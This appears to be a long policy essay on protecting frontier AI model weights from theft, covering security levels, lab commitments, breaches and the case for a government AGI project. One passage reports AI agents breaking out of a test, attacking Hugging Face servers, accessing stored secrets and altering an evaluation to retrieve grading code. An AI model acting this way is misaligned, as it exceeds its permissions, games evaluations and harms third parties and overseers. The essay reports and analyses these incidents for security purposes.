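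A fall of 40 points would be large, but it may be possible. Aschenbrenner cites an unnamed security expert who thought China could probably steal AGI weights even after an all-out private security effort, if this was its top priority. The expert thought that only something like a government project could reduce the probability to single digits. If the probability without such security is 90 per cent, a private effort that reduces it to 55 per cent does not justify a 10 per cent slowdown, but an effort that reduces it to 9 per cent easily does.

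One lab can do little alone to reduce the country's risk. In the earlier example, three labs each have an independent 20 per cent risk of theft a year, so the chance that at least one model is stolen within three years is 87 per cent. If one lab becomes perfectly secure, that chance falls by only 13 points, to 74 per cent, because a thief can still steal from the other two. The secure lab, meanwhile, has fallen 3.6 months behind its competitors.

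If all three labs reduced their risk to 1.2 per cent a year, the probability of at least one theft would fall to 10 per cent. That drop of 77 percentage points would justify a slowdown of up to 19 per cent. Aschenbrenner is therefore right that the labs could gain together from security that none would choose alone, as long as the slowdown is not much larger than the one in his example.

The trade-off also improves if the strictest rules apply for a shorter time. Over 12 months, a 10 per cent slowdown shortens the lead by only 1.2 months, so a fall of about 13 points is enough. Even a 30 per cent slowdown would shorten it by 3.6 months, the same as a 10 per cent slowdown over three years.

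This supports the task force's plan to prepare early and turn on full protection only when a model needs it. Nevo argues that developing the tools does not in itself slow AI progress. Aschenbrenner wants labs to tighten security gradually from now on, because he expects a sudden crackdown on unprepared labs to slow research much more. Labs could combine the two approaches by practising with the new systems before they depend on them. But if switching takes six months, they would have to decide to switch well before they knew exactly what their next model could do.

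### What the sum leaves out

The calculation treats the effect of a theft as fixed, but a leader that works faster than the thief can rebuild its lead, and repeated thefts can keep the lead small. Automated AI research would change both the loss from a theft and the loss from a slowdown. In the earlier example, where automation tripled the leader's pace for a year, the leader lost 12 months of ordinary progress to a theft at the start. If security slowed its work by 10 per cent during that year, it would lose 3.6 months of ordinary progress, so security would have to reduce the probability of theft by 30 percentage points to make up for the slowdown.

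The calculation also treats every month of lead as equally valuable, but a six-month safety pause needs a lead of at least six months. A 10 per cent slowdown over three years would cut the United States' lead from nine months to 5.4, too short for the pause even if nobody stole anything. With an 8 per cent slowdown, the lead would be just over six months.

The sum leaves out some costs, such as the income a lab gives up by keeping its best model on an isolated network. Labs could also lose some of their best researchers to strict vetting, since Thiergart estimates that a very high proportion of labs' technical staff are not US citizens.

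However, this calculation includes only the lead over China. Aschenbrenner also worries that terrorists or rogue states could steal a model, remove its safeguards and use it to make new weapons. For someone who shares this worry, security could be worth even a 30 per cent slowdown. But SL3 or SL4 should stop most of these thieves, so protection against them may not require SL5.

Sabotage is a stronger reason to reach SL5. Thiergart thinks that once AI systems do most of the research, a rival state will have much more reason to damage the leader's models or training data, and that the leader might never regain its position after such an attack. Many defences against theft would also make sabotage harder, and could help contain a model that tried to copy itself out of the lab.

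## How secure the labs are, and whether they can improve in time

Frontier labs do not publish their security level on RAND's scale, and the details would help a thief. The public has to rely on a few informed guesses. The best known, from 2024 and 2025, suggest that most labs at the time could stop an opportunistic hacker but probably not a leading intelligence service.

Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, put most labs between SL2 and SL3. He runs Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies how people could misuse AI. He worked on security at Anthropic until 2022, when its security team was two people working part time. By early 2024 the team had grown to a few dozen. In May 2025 Thiergart thought that most labs were finishing SL2 and moving firmly into SL3, that a few of the most advanced might have started on SL4, and that some were still well below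 the rest. She said researchers sometimes kept weights on their own laptops. By RAND's definition, a lab that allows this has not reached SL3.

Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, was harsher, placing OpenAI and Anthropic at SL2, though he thought Google might be at SL3. His standard is stricter than RAND's, because he requires a 95 per cent chance of stopping a given grade of attacker from stealing the weights within two months. His main worry was insiders. He assumed that about 1,000 employees at a company like OpenAI worked with the weights in their daily research, while RAND suggests that no more than 20 people at an SL3 lab should be allowed to copy them.

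The number of people with access to the weights greatly affects the chance that at least one of them is a spy. Dean assumes that about 0.5 per cent of the employees who know a leading American lab's most valuable secrets are passing them to China, roughly the proportion of spies among the most important staff of the Manhattan Project. If the same rate applied independently to everyone with access to the weights, a group of 20 would have a 10 per cent chance of including at least one spy, and a group of 1,000 would almost certainly include one. The rate is a guess, but even at a tenth of it, the group of 1,000 would have a 39 per cent chance of including a spy.

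Anthropic, at least, has improved since these estimates. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort that began in April, after Anthropic's security team decided that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its new model, Mythos Preview, was good enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and its staff were using AI agents on a scale that its monitoring was not designed for. Anthropic reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold the weights, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the targets for returning to their old work.

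No law required this, so a lab can slow down for security despite competition. Still, most of these measures are what RAND expects at SL3. Anthropic has one SL4 measure, a limit on outgoing data, but not the physically separate machines that SL4 requires. A fair guess is that Anthropic is now at SL3 with parts of SL4. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic admitted to errors in its security processes and said that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

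### What the labs have promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safety and security measures kept the risk acceptable. If the measures were not ready in time, Anthropic would pause, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. (GovAI is a research centre for AI governance.)

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this promise with a list of what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and a list of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July, includes security at roughly SL4 only on the industry list. Anthropic recommends that level for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to design new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that can automate AI research or dramatically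 speed it up. Anthropic itself promises to keep at least its present protections, explore stronger ones, and record and analyse all its important AI development.

Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused while the others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the employee who led the rewrite, adds that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. Both points may be right, but a promise that depends on competitors is least reliable in a close race, when a theft would do the most harm.

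Anthropic's one remaining promise to delay depends on the same condition. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, Anthropic promises to hold the model back until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

Part of the industry's list already applies to Anthropic. The company considers AI research dramatically faster once it observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate, with automation as a plausible cause. In an amended filing for its stock-market listing in November 2026, it said it had met this threshold, based on expectations for future models rather than observations of current ones. Anthropic recommends that a lab in this position be able to argue that even attackers backed by leading states are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by stealing its weights.

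Anthropic thinks SL4 would probably be enough for this. But SL4 is not meant to stop a top-priority state operation, so it would not provide the secrecy that Aschenbrenner's case for a sprint requires, even if every lab followed the recommendation.

Anthropic has also raised its threshold for treating a model as a weapons risk. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make new weapons, and now covers only AI that could stand in for rare experts. The company says its models may already give such people significant help but do not meet the new definition. Under the old wording, they might well have triggered the recommendation for SL4.

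Anthropic has loosened its promises, but in return it now publishes dated goals and reports on whether it has met them. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets a goal of "major hardening" of its internal systems by July 2027, defined as achieving a strong majority of the items on a list of improvements. By January 2027, Anthropic wants to have central records of all its critical AI development and to use AI to search them for signs of theft or sabotage. It calls these public goals rather than hard commitments.

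One of the goals shows how difficult the top level of security is to reach. Anthropic's *Previous goals* records that in February the company was considering a very small mock research lab under extreme security, with isolated networks and matching physical protection. It later set a deadline of 15 May for listing the components and estimating the costs, then postponed it to 30 September to free people for more urgent security work. In May it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed". By October it had built prototypes to measure how much such a network would slow its work, but had not focused on physical protection. It plans to run some finished models in isolated environments soon.

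OpenAI and Google DeepMind had promised less when Nevo reviewed their policies in 2025. For models that would substantially help someone cause mass casualties, DeepMind planned only SL2, which is not meant to stop a criminal syndicate or an insider. Nevo found that OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security measure, even for models that would make chemical or biological attacks significantly more likely. DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework listed a higher level, roughly SL4, for models that could do AI research almost without people, but it presented these levels as recommendations. None of the three companies had promised to reach SL5 by any date.

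### Thefts and breaches so far

Bengio and colleagues found no publicly confirmed theft of weights from inside a lab's defences up to December 2025, and the best-known incidents of 2026 were not thefts of this kind. Thieves have taken many other things, and The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* lists two cases. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and saw details of how it designed its AI. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing AI trade secrets. Thiergart says Ding took more than 500 documents about chip design.

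Someone who could take those documents could not necessarily have taken a model, but the Google case shows that even a company with a strong reputation for security can miss an employee copying secret files. In March 2026, leaked documents revealed Anthropic's Mythos to the public before its release (Curry, 2026, *Leaked Anthropic AI Model Raises 'Unprecedented' Security Concerns*). Suppliers have had breaches too. Ladish describes how Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers that may have included teenagers, stole source code from Nvidia and Microsoft in 2022, along with the login details of 71,000 Nvidia employees. The group did not need a state's advanced tools to do this.

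The most revealing incidents involved the labs' own models. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, in what OpenAI called an "unprecedented cyber incident" (O'Brien, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, 2026). The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and got into OpenAI's own systems, where they reached hundreds of stored secrets (International Business Times, *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules*, 2026). METR, which investigated, thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

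*Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. Three days later, according to OpenAI, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), five agents ran commands on OpenAI's research computers, changed the settings of an evaluation and retrieved private grading code.

Grading code is much smaller than a file of weights, so a limit on outgoing data could still have stopped a theft of the weights. But the ability to run commands on a research computer is the sort of access a thief would want first, and the agents got it without a spy agency's help. OpenAI was also slow to react. *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked Hugging Face In July* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that there were warning signs two months before the attack, and that OpenAI has acknowledged that some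 early signs should have led to a faster response. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (James, 2026) cites a report that the company needed ten days to tell the victim whose models were responsible.

Anthropic found three cases in which its models had got into other organisations' computers during tests. An outside tester had left the internet connection open by mistake, so the models did not have to break out of the test environment. Anthropic concluded that its tests had depended largely on a single layer of defence. Even SL3 requires two layers around the weights. Anthropic does not say that its weights had only one, but the mistake shows how easily a company can wrongly believe it has closed a connection.

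Another of Anthropic's mistakes lasted much longer. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's second risk report, notes that Anthropic overlooked a gap in its filters against weapons misuse for eleven months. The filters do not guard the weights, and nobody was trying to hide the gap.

### Why the lack of known thefts is weak evidence

Spies who succeed have good reason to keep quiet, and some evidence suggests that their operations often stay secret. Ladish notes that most of the targets listed in leaked US National Security Agency records do not appear among publicly known attacks.

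Chinese operations can also last for years before anyone exposes them. In August 2026 the US Justice Department seized domains belonging to a group of Chinese contractors whose clients included the Ministry of State Security. The group had been active since May 2018, according to *Dark models* (Lee, 2026). If a comparable group had stolen a lab's weights in 2024 and stayed hidden for as long, the public would not find out until 2032.

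The absence of any publicly known theft is stronger evidence that none has happened if a theft would be likely to become public. Suppose, for illustration, that someone put the chance that a state had already stolen a frontier model at 30 per cent. If such a theft had an 80 per cent chance of becoming public by now, hearing of none should lower that estimate to about 8 per cent. If it had only a 10 per cent chance of becoming public, the estimate should fall only to about 28 per cent.

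The labs may also have been lucky. Until recently, a leading state may have had better targets than AI models for its few top-priority operations. A model that can do AI research would be a much more valuable target, so the labs' record from before such models existed is weak evidence of how secure they will be afterward.

When Dean anonymously polled security professionals at workshops, there was strong consensus that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. He took this as a sign that current security was far from adequate. People who attend AI security workshops are probably more worried than most, but they also know more about the labs' defences.

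### When the highest level could be ready

Published estimates of when labs could reach SL5 range from late 2027 to 2029, but they rest on different assumptions about who does the work.

| Source | Made in | Assumption | SL5 possible by |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 2024 | About five years to develop and install what is missing | About 2029 |
| Dean | April 2025 | Government makes it a top priority, and AI does much of the work | Late 2027 |
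| Nevo | 2025 | Government leads an effort lasting two to three years | About 2028, if it had started at once |
| Thiergart and colleagues | March 2026 | Labs start on the slowest parts now | 2028 or 2029 |

The figure of "five years of research" comes from RAND's 2023 interim report, though people often quote it as a separate estimate. Ladish's use of it in his talk isn't independent support, because he took it from the report, said he couldn't judge whether it was right, and hoped that someone would prove it wrong.

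Dean's date is the earliest because he assumes a crisis. In his forecast, the US government learns of the theft in the AI 2027 scenario within a month and helps the leading lab. The lab then needs about 12 months to go from SL3 to SL5, with help from AI systems that are better at security than any human. Most of the professionals he polled agreed that SL5 would need government help, and there was some consensus that reaching it would take more than six months even as a top priority. His date therefore shows how fast the work might go after a theft, but it doesn't predict what companies will do before one.

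The task force's six months for the switch apply only to a lab that has already put up its buildings, bought suitable chips and vetted its staff. In May 2025 Thiergart hoped to make that switch possible by the middle of 2028. She thought the effort was already about three years late.

The labs expect to need the protection sooner. Anthropic considers it plausible that as early as the beginning of 2027 its models could do, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields such as weapons and AI. If Anthropic's earliest date and the task force's target are both right, the company would have such a model for one to nearly three years before it could fully protect it. OpenAI's date of 2028 for automated researchers leaves a shorter gap, or possibly none.

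Outside evidence supports AI companies' predictions of fast progress, though the companies also have reasons to make them, since such predictions attract investors and staff. In August Anthropic reported signs that its models' ability to do research was improving faster, but said that its own research was not yet twice as fast (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). In November METR found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. This is a different measure, but METR also thought that the August report had understated the acceleration.

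Faster AI research makes security upgrades more likely to come too late, because construction and background checks do not speed up with it. Suppose a lab needs 30 months to prepare for SL5. If its models improve at twice the old rate during that time, they will advance as much as they previously would have in five years. A plan that seemed early when the lab adopted it could then finish too late, even if the lab met every deadline.

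The date of full automation is also too late a deadline for securing the labs. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* objected that the argument in an earlier Anthropic report missed the possibility of a large speedup before AI could do all the research. Anyone who stole the weights would gain from that speedup too. By this reasoning, the labs should already have had protection against states when METR measured the acceleration this autumn.

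SL4 seems more attainable in time than SL5. Thiergart thinks a lab can reach it without the coordination between industry and government that SL5 requires, and Ladish thought commercial incentives might be enough to get some companies to SL4. A lab that hardened its systems during 2027 and moved its best model to separate machines might reach SL4 by 2028. It could also keep finished models at an isolated site, which RAND considers possible with existing technology. But that site would protect only the copies inside it, and a thief could still try to steal the weights wherever the lab was training or changing them.

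### How AI changes the odds

AI has made break-ins much cheaper. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) that both OpenAI models took over its hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The network was well protected, and nobody had deliberately left a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

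On RAND's scale, an amateur's budget of $1,000 would pay for five such runs, and a criminal syndicate's $1 million would pay for nearly 6,000. But the test was easier than an attack on a real lab. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a mistake in the setup gave the models extra access at the start. Nobody was defending the test network, whereas frontier labs employ people to notice intruders. At SL4 or above, an intruder would also have to send a very large file out over a very slow connection.

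Few attackers can use these models without safeguards today. But if Chinese open-weight models stay four to six months behind at hacking, anyone could download one about as good as GPT-6.2 Astra by the middle of 2027, around the date of Anthropic's hardening goal.

Hackers already use weaker models to attack governments. Lee describes a July attack on Taiwan that Dream, an Israeli security firm, called the first nearly autonomous AI attack on a government. Up to eight AI agents worked for four days, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. TeamT5, a Taiwanese firm, found that Chinese state-linked groups launched more than twice as many attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open models for some of the work.

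This could undermine one of the assumptions behind RAND's scale. Ladish says that advanced states could already break into almost any target, but had to choose carefully. An unknown software flaw could cost millions of dollars to find, and an attacker who used it risked losing it, because the victim might notice and the software's maker would then repair it. If AI can find replacements cheaply, states can use the best flaws they have found on more targets. A lab that China once ranked too low for a serious attack might then face one.

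Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first, as the makers of Firefox did with Mythos Preview. A lab has its own source code and can test its systems as often as it likes, while an intruder risks discovery with each attempt. It also has its newest model before anyone else, often by weeks or months. Since developing Mythos Preview, Anthropic has used its models to look for weaknesses in the closed environments where it trains and tests them, and AI now reviews changes to its infrastructure code. In all 24 comparisons, one of its automated systems matched or beat the best human attempts to get past its weapons filters. The system took a day or two, while the human contest had taken weeks or months.

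Defenders are often slow to use such advantages. Nevo points out that attackers can try a new tool immediately, while a company has to evaluate it, approve it and install the repairs without breaking anything that depends on the old software. A lab that adds code, servers and agents every week also keeps creating new flaws. Anthropic was in that position in April, even though it had one of the best hacking models in the world.

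Repairing software also does nothing to stop many of the attacks on RAND's list. Twelve of the 38 methods involve recruiting or planting people, or reaching the machines in person. AI can help a lab watch for suspicious behaviour, but it can't do much to help an engineer whose family a foreign government has threatened. AI agents are also a new kind of insider. Labs give them broad access to make them useful, so an agent that misbehaves, or that a spy has redirected, may already be inside the defences that keep strangers out.

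AI will probably help a well-run lab reach SL3 or SL4 sooner and also make those levels more necessary, because criminals will be able to do what only states could do before. It will help least with SL5, where the slowest work is on buildings, chips and people. In Dean's forecast, superhuman AI systems overcome this by planning and supervising the defences. But a lab would have to build those systems first and keep them on its existing network while they worked, where they would be the most valuable thing to steal.

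## Whether a government project would keep secrets better

Aschenbrenner's claim that only the state can protect AGI rests largely on an unnamed security expert who thought China could probably steal the weights despite an all-out private effort to protect them. Getting the probability of theft down to single digits would take, "more or less, a government project".

The expert thought a government project was necessary for single-digit odds of theft, which doesn't mean that any government project would achieve them. Aschenbrenner also gives no time period for those odds. A 9 per cent chance of losing the weights over three years is an annual risk of about 3 per cent, whereas a 9 per cent annual risk is about a 25 per cent chance of theft within three years. And a "government project" could be anything from a government-owned laboratory to a few companies working under government guard.

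Readers can't tell whether the expert had ever worked against Chinese spies, had security services to sell, or was one of several people Aschenbrenner asked. It seems reasonable to treat the estimate as one informed opinion, passed on by someone who favours a government project. RAND and most of the professionals Dean polled also expected labs to need the government's help to reach SL5. But agencies can help without running a project, and neither source supports the single-digit figure. The RAND experts who thought nothing could seriously hinder a top-priority operation would presumably expect a government project to fail too.

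### What a state can add

| Task | What a company can do | What a government can add |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting staff | Interview references and check records it can lawfully obtain | Search criminal, financial and intelligence records, and use polygraph tests |
| Deterring insiders | Dismiss or sue them, or report a theft of trade secrets | Classify the work and prosecute leaks as crimes against national security |
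| Finding spies | Monitor its own offices and networks | Get surveillance warrants, and spy on the foreign agency itself |
| Guarding sites | Hire guards | Use soldiers and military bases |
| Testing defences | Hire skilled attackers | Use hackers from the National Security Agency (NSA), who break into foreign networks for a living |

Companies can hire some of this expertise. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and that Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence for jobs that involve monitoring its own staff. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and the company's board includes Paul Nakasone, who once ran the NSA. But former officials no longer have the government's legal powers, so they can't intercept a Chinese agency's messages or search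 a suspect's home.

The state would probably help most with counter-intelligence, because an agency with its own sources in Beijing may hear of an operation before it reaches the lab. Anthropic says in its stock-market filing that people using false identities have tried to get jobs there, and that it expects more to try. A company can check these applicants' documents, but an intelligence service might already know who they work for.

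The government could use most of these powers without running the project itself. American defence companies already employ people with security clearances and do classified work in buildings that the government inspects. These companies have a mixed record of keeping secrets. In 2009 The Wall Street Journal reported that hackers had copied several terabytes of data about the F-35 fighter. They did not seem to have reached the most sensitive files, which were on computers with no internet connection.

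Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, proposes something similar for AI. He thinks a full Manhattan Project may not be necessary. For the riskiest models, he wants government-audited data centres, staff with security clearances, and a classification system that treats the models and the methods behind them as state secrets. Low-risk models would remain unregulated. This could provide much of the protection that Aschenbrenner's expert had in mind while leaving the labs in private hands. But the government would have to persuade or compel several companies to accept the slowdown, whereas it could order its own project to accept it.

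### Gladstone AI's investigation

The most detailed public case for government involvement is *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), from Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI risks. It describes a 12-month investigation in which Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 people, including lab researchers and executives, intelligence professionals and former state hackers. In November 2024 they also toured an AI data centre with former special forces soldiers, who looked for ways to attack it.

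They concluded that China had "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier lab. A former OpenAI researcher told them about two security flaws at the company. One gave people access to the weights of its most valuable model. In his assessment, the other would have let any employee copy weights from the servers unnoticed. He said managers knew about both flaws and left them unrepaired for months.

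At the data centre, one of the soldiers thought an attacker could destroy a vital component for less than $20,000. The centre's head of security estimated that repairs would take at least six months. Such an attack would be sabotage rather than theft, but the weakness suggests that the people who planned the building's security had not planned for attacks by states.

Some of the security flaws that Harris and Harris found at the labs would remain in a government project. ASPEED, a Taiwanese company, makes about 70 per cent of the world's baseboard management controllers, small chips that monitor a server and keep running when the server is off. Spies who got into ASPEED might be able to reach servers in many data centres. Harris and Harris warn that a national project built with today's components could contain Chinese back doors from the start.

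Their sources did not think the government could secure AGI quickly, either. One expert who often works with the labs estimated that reaching SL4 would take at least 18 months to two years, and that SL5 would almost certainly require new data centres. A former officer of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, said that even people who understand security underestimate how hard SL5 would be. Another former state hacker thought the government could do it, but did not know of any ultra-secure project of that size.

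Much of this is impossible to check, because nearly all the sources are anonymous and Harris and Harris blacked out many passages. Their claim that China has penetrated the labs relies heavily on the judgement of a former defence official with long experience of counter-intelligence. In an earlier investigation, lab insiders told them that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models, but nobody has publicly confirmed such a theft. The insiders may have been repeating rumours or may have known about thefts that the labs never admitted. The account of OpenAI's flaws is more useful because it is specific, but the researcher did not know whether the company had since fixed them.

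Harris and Harris want many of their measures whether or not there is a national project. They found that US intelligence gave the labs no regular updates about the threats they faced, and they want the government to start providing such updates. They also want intelligence agencies to help design the data centres and the chips.

### What the Manhattan Project's spies gave Moscow

The Manhattan Project had much of what Aschenbrenner asks for. AI Frontiers describes how its scientists lived at Los Alamos, a fenced town that was on no map, where the authorities monitored all contact with the outside world and kept working groups apart. The government checked the backgrounds of the project's employees, who numbered nearly 129,000 at its peak. The project kept the bomb secret from Germany and Japan, but not from the Soviet Union.

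At least four people at Los Alamos spied for Moscow: Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer. Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had come with the British team, handed over a description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, weeks before the first American test. The Soviet Union exploded a close copy in August 1949. Fuchs did not confess until 1950. The public learned about Hall only in the 1990s, and about Seborer in 2019.

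Estimates of how much time the spies saved the Soviet bomb programme range from 18 months to about three years. A committee of the US Congress concluded in 1951 that they had advanced it by at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway thought, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), that without intelligence from the West the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952. The time saved is hard to estimate because Soviet scientists also had to wait for scarce uranium, and because Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief who ran the programme, distrusted the stolen information and made them check it.

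The American monopoly on the bomb lasted just over four years. By these estimates, it would have lasted between five and a half and seven years without the spies, so spying shortened it by between about a quarter and two-fifths.

Stealing model weights would do more damage than stealing a bomb design, because the weights are the finished product rather than instructions for making it. Fuchs told the Soviet Union what to build, but it still needed mines, reactors, a plutonium plant and four years of work. Someone who stole a model the size of Kimi K3 would need eight chips to run it, and could check that it worked by asking it some questions. A shortage of chips would limit how many copies the thief could run, but even one would be useful.

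The Manhattan Project is poor evidence that a government could protect AGI. Its secrecy was good enough for the bomb because the United States kept most of its lead after the project's secrets leaked, but a leak of the newest model's weights would eliminate the country's lead in models.

### Breaches of US agencies

Modern agencies have also lost large amounts of sensitive data. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management, which kept the files of people who had applied for security clearances, discovered that hackers had copied the records of about 22 million people. American officials blamed China. The files listed applicants' relatives, foreign contacts and money troubles, which would help a spy decide whom to approach. They probably include many of the people a government AI project would want to hire from other secret programmes.

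Two years earlier Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor with a top-secret clearance, had copied a huge number of the agency's documents and given many of them to journalists. Anne Neuberger, the NSA's chief risk officer after the leak, told AI Frontiers that the agency had to recognise that "trusted insiders could pose real threats". It began to require two people to approve high-risk tasks and decisions about sensitive data. It also monitored staff for unusual behaviour and held independent audits. The SL5 Task Force's draft standard has the same two-person rule for critical operations on the weights.

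The new controls did not end the losses. In 2016 the FBI arrested Harold Martin, another NSA contractor, who had taken home about 50 terabytes of data over about two decades. That year a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the NSA's own hacking tools. A CIA employee also stole that agency's hacking tools, which WikiLeaks published in 2017. The CIA's internal inquiry found that he had taken at least 180 gigabytes and perhaps as much as 34 terabytes. The larger figure is enough for more than 20 copies of Kimi K3. The inquiry concluded that if WikiLeaks had not published the tools, the CIA might still not have known they had been stolen.

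These cases make governments look worse at keeping secrets than they are, since the public rarely hears about secrets that an agency still keeps. The US Air Force first flew its F-117 stealth aircraft in 1981 and did not admit it existed until 1988. But the cases still show that government ownership does not guarantee strict security. The CIA's inquiry found that staff in the unit that made the hacking tools shared administrator passwords, and that there were no effective controls on removable drives. A frontier lab that worked this way would fall well short of SL3.

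A government that applied the SL5 measures in full would be much harder to steal from than the CIA was in 2016. But putting the chance that a top-priority Chinese operation would succeed over several years below 10% still looks optimistic, because no agency has publicly shown that it can protect something so valuable for so long while hundreds of researchers work on it every day.

### One project or several

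Merging the labs would give spies fewer targets. In the earlier example, three labs, each with an independent 20 per cent risk of theft a year, had an 87 per cent chance of at least one theft within three years. For one project with the same annual risk, the chance is 49 per cent.

The risk would rise, however, because a single project would be a more valuable target, and China could direct its best operations at it instead of dividing them among three labs. The three labs together have a 49 per cent chance of at least one theft in a year, so the merger would make a theft more likely only if the project's own annual risk rose from 20 per cent to above 49 per cent. If the labs shared so many weaknesses that a thief who could rob one could always rob the others, any rise above 20 per cent would be enough. The real threshold is somewhere in between, so merging probably helps unless it makes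 the attacks much stronger.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, considered the same trade-off in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) and found the overall effect on security unclear. A single project would leave less to defend, but it might provoke more serious attempts at theft, and the government could instead help several companies with their security. They lean against centralising, mainly because whoever ran the only project would have enormous power and no domestic competitor to check it.

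The merger reduces the number of targets only if the companies stop training frontier models; otherwise the project is a fourth target. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that the government might use the Defense Production Act, which lets it compel companies to accept defence contracts. It could then take so much compute that nobody else could train a frontier model. Whether this would work without the approval of Congress or the courts is contested. She takes no position on whether to centralise, but warns that an incautious, poorly secured project could harm national security more than leaving AGI to the companies would.

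China would also know about the project. Everyone whom Harris and Harris asked agreed that the United States could not hide the project's electricity use. The government could make the project less conspicuous by spreading it over several sites, but intelligence specialists thought the connections between the sites would be too easy to attack. Harris and Harris expect China to respond by speeding up its own programme and trying to disrupt the American one.

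This objection was stronger in 2024, when Aschenbrenner could still take comfort in thinking that China's leaders had not grasped the importance of AGI. Since then, the American president has publicly signed an agreement on "super intelligence" with the heads of the largest AI companies, and OpenAI has announced when it expects to have automated researchers. China's leaders have therefore had plenty of warning, though a national project would still reveal which building to target.

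### Researchers who might not get a clearance

A senior researcher at a leading lab told Harris and Harris that well over half of frontier researchers were born abroad, and that a fairly high share were Chinese nationals. AI Frontiers cites an estimate that nearly half of the world's top AI researchers come from China, based on where they took their first degrees. An ordinary government background check can take months or years, and American investigators can't easily interview someone's former neighbours in Beijing.

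The concern is mostly about pressure rather than loyalty. The intelligence professionals told Harris and Harris that Chinese officials may start by limiting a relative's medical care or career, and can go as far as imprisoning family members. A researcher who wants nothing to do with the Chinese government might still give in to protect a parent in Shanghai. The interviewees said China also puts this pressure on Americans of Chinese descent.

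But excluding everyone born abroad would be a crude defence. Of the four known spies at Los Alamos, only Fuchs was foreign-born, and Snowden and Martin were both Americans with clearances. The rule would also have kept out Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe, two of the Manhattan Project's most important physicists.

People who are turned away may also take their skills elsewhere. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who had worked for the US military, lost his clearance in 1950 because officials suspected him of being a communist. The United States let him leave for China in 1955, and he later led China's missile programme.

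Harris and Harris want the government to clear top foreign researchers rather than exclude them. They suggest expanding Limited Access Authorization, which helps US national laboratories employ noncitizens. They also want better vetting, because the present process ignores a lot of public and commercial data. One specialist told them that a criminal record in one county may go unnoticed after the person moves to another.

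Some researchers would refuse to join. Dean Ball, then at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would go to a start-up instead. A project could lose fewer people by applying its strictest rules only to the few who need direct access to the weights, as Nevo recommends. If AI models do most of the research, a small team with security clearances might accomplish what now takes a whole lab, and losing some foreign researchers would matter less than it does today.

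### What Washington has done by December 2026

The US government has so far chosen to work with the labs rather than take them over. On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the four layers of control the accord calls for: controls on the models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and oversight by a board committee.

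None of these layers, as Mascellino describes them, is aimed at thieves. The accord asks companies to keep their models from hacking other people's systems, but it sets no standard for protecting the models from theft. Some of the controls might help anyway, since an auditor looking for a model trying to escape could also notice an intruder. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

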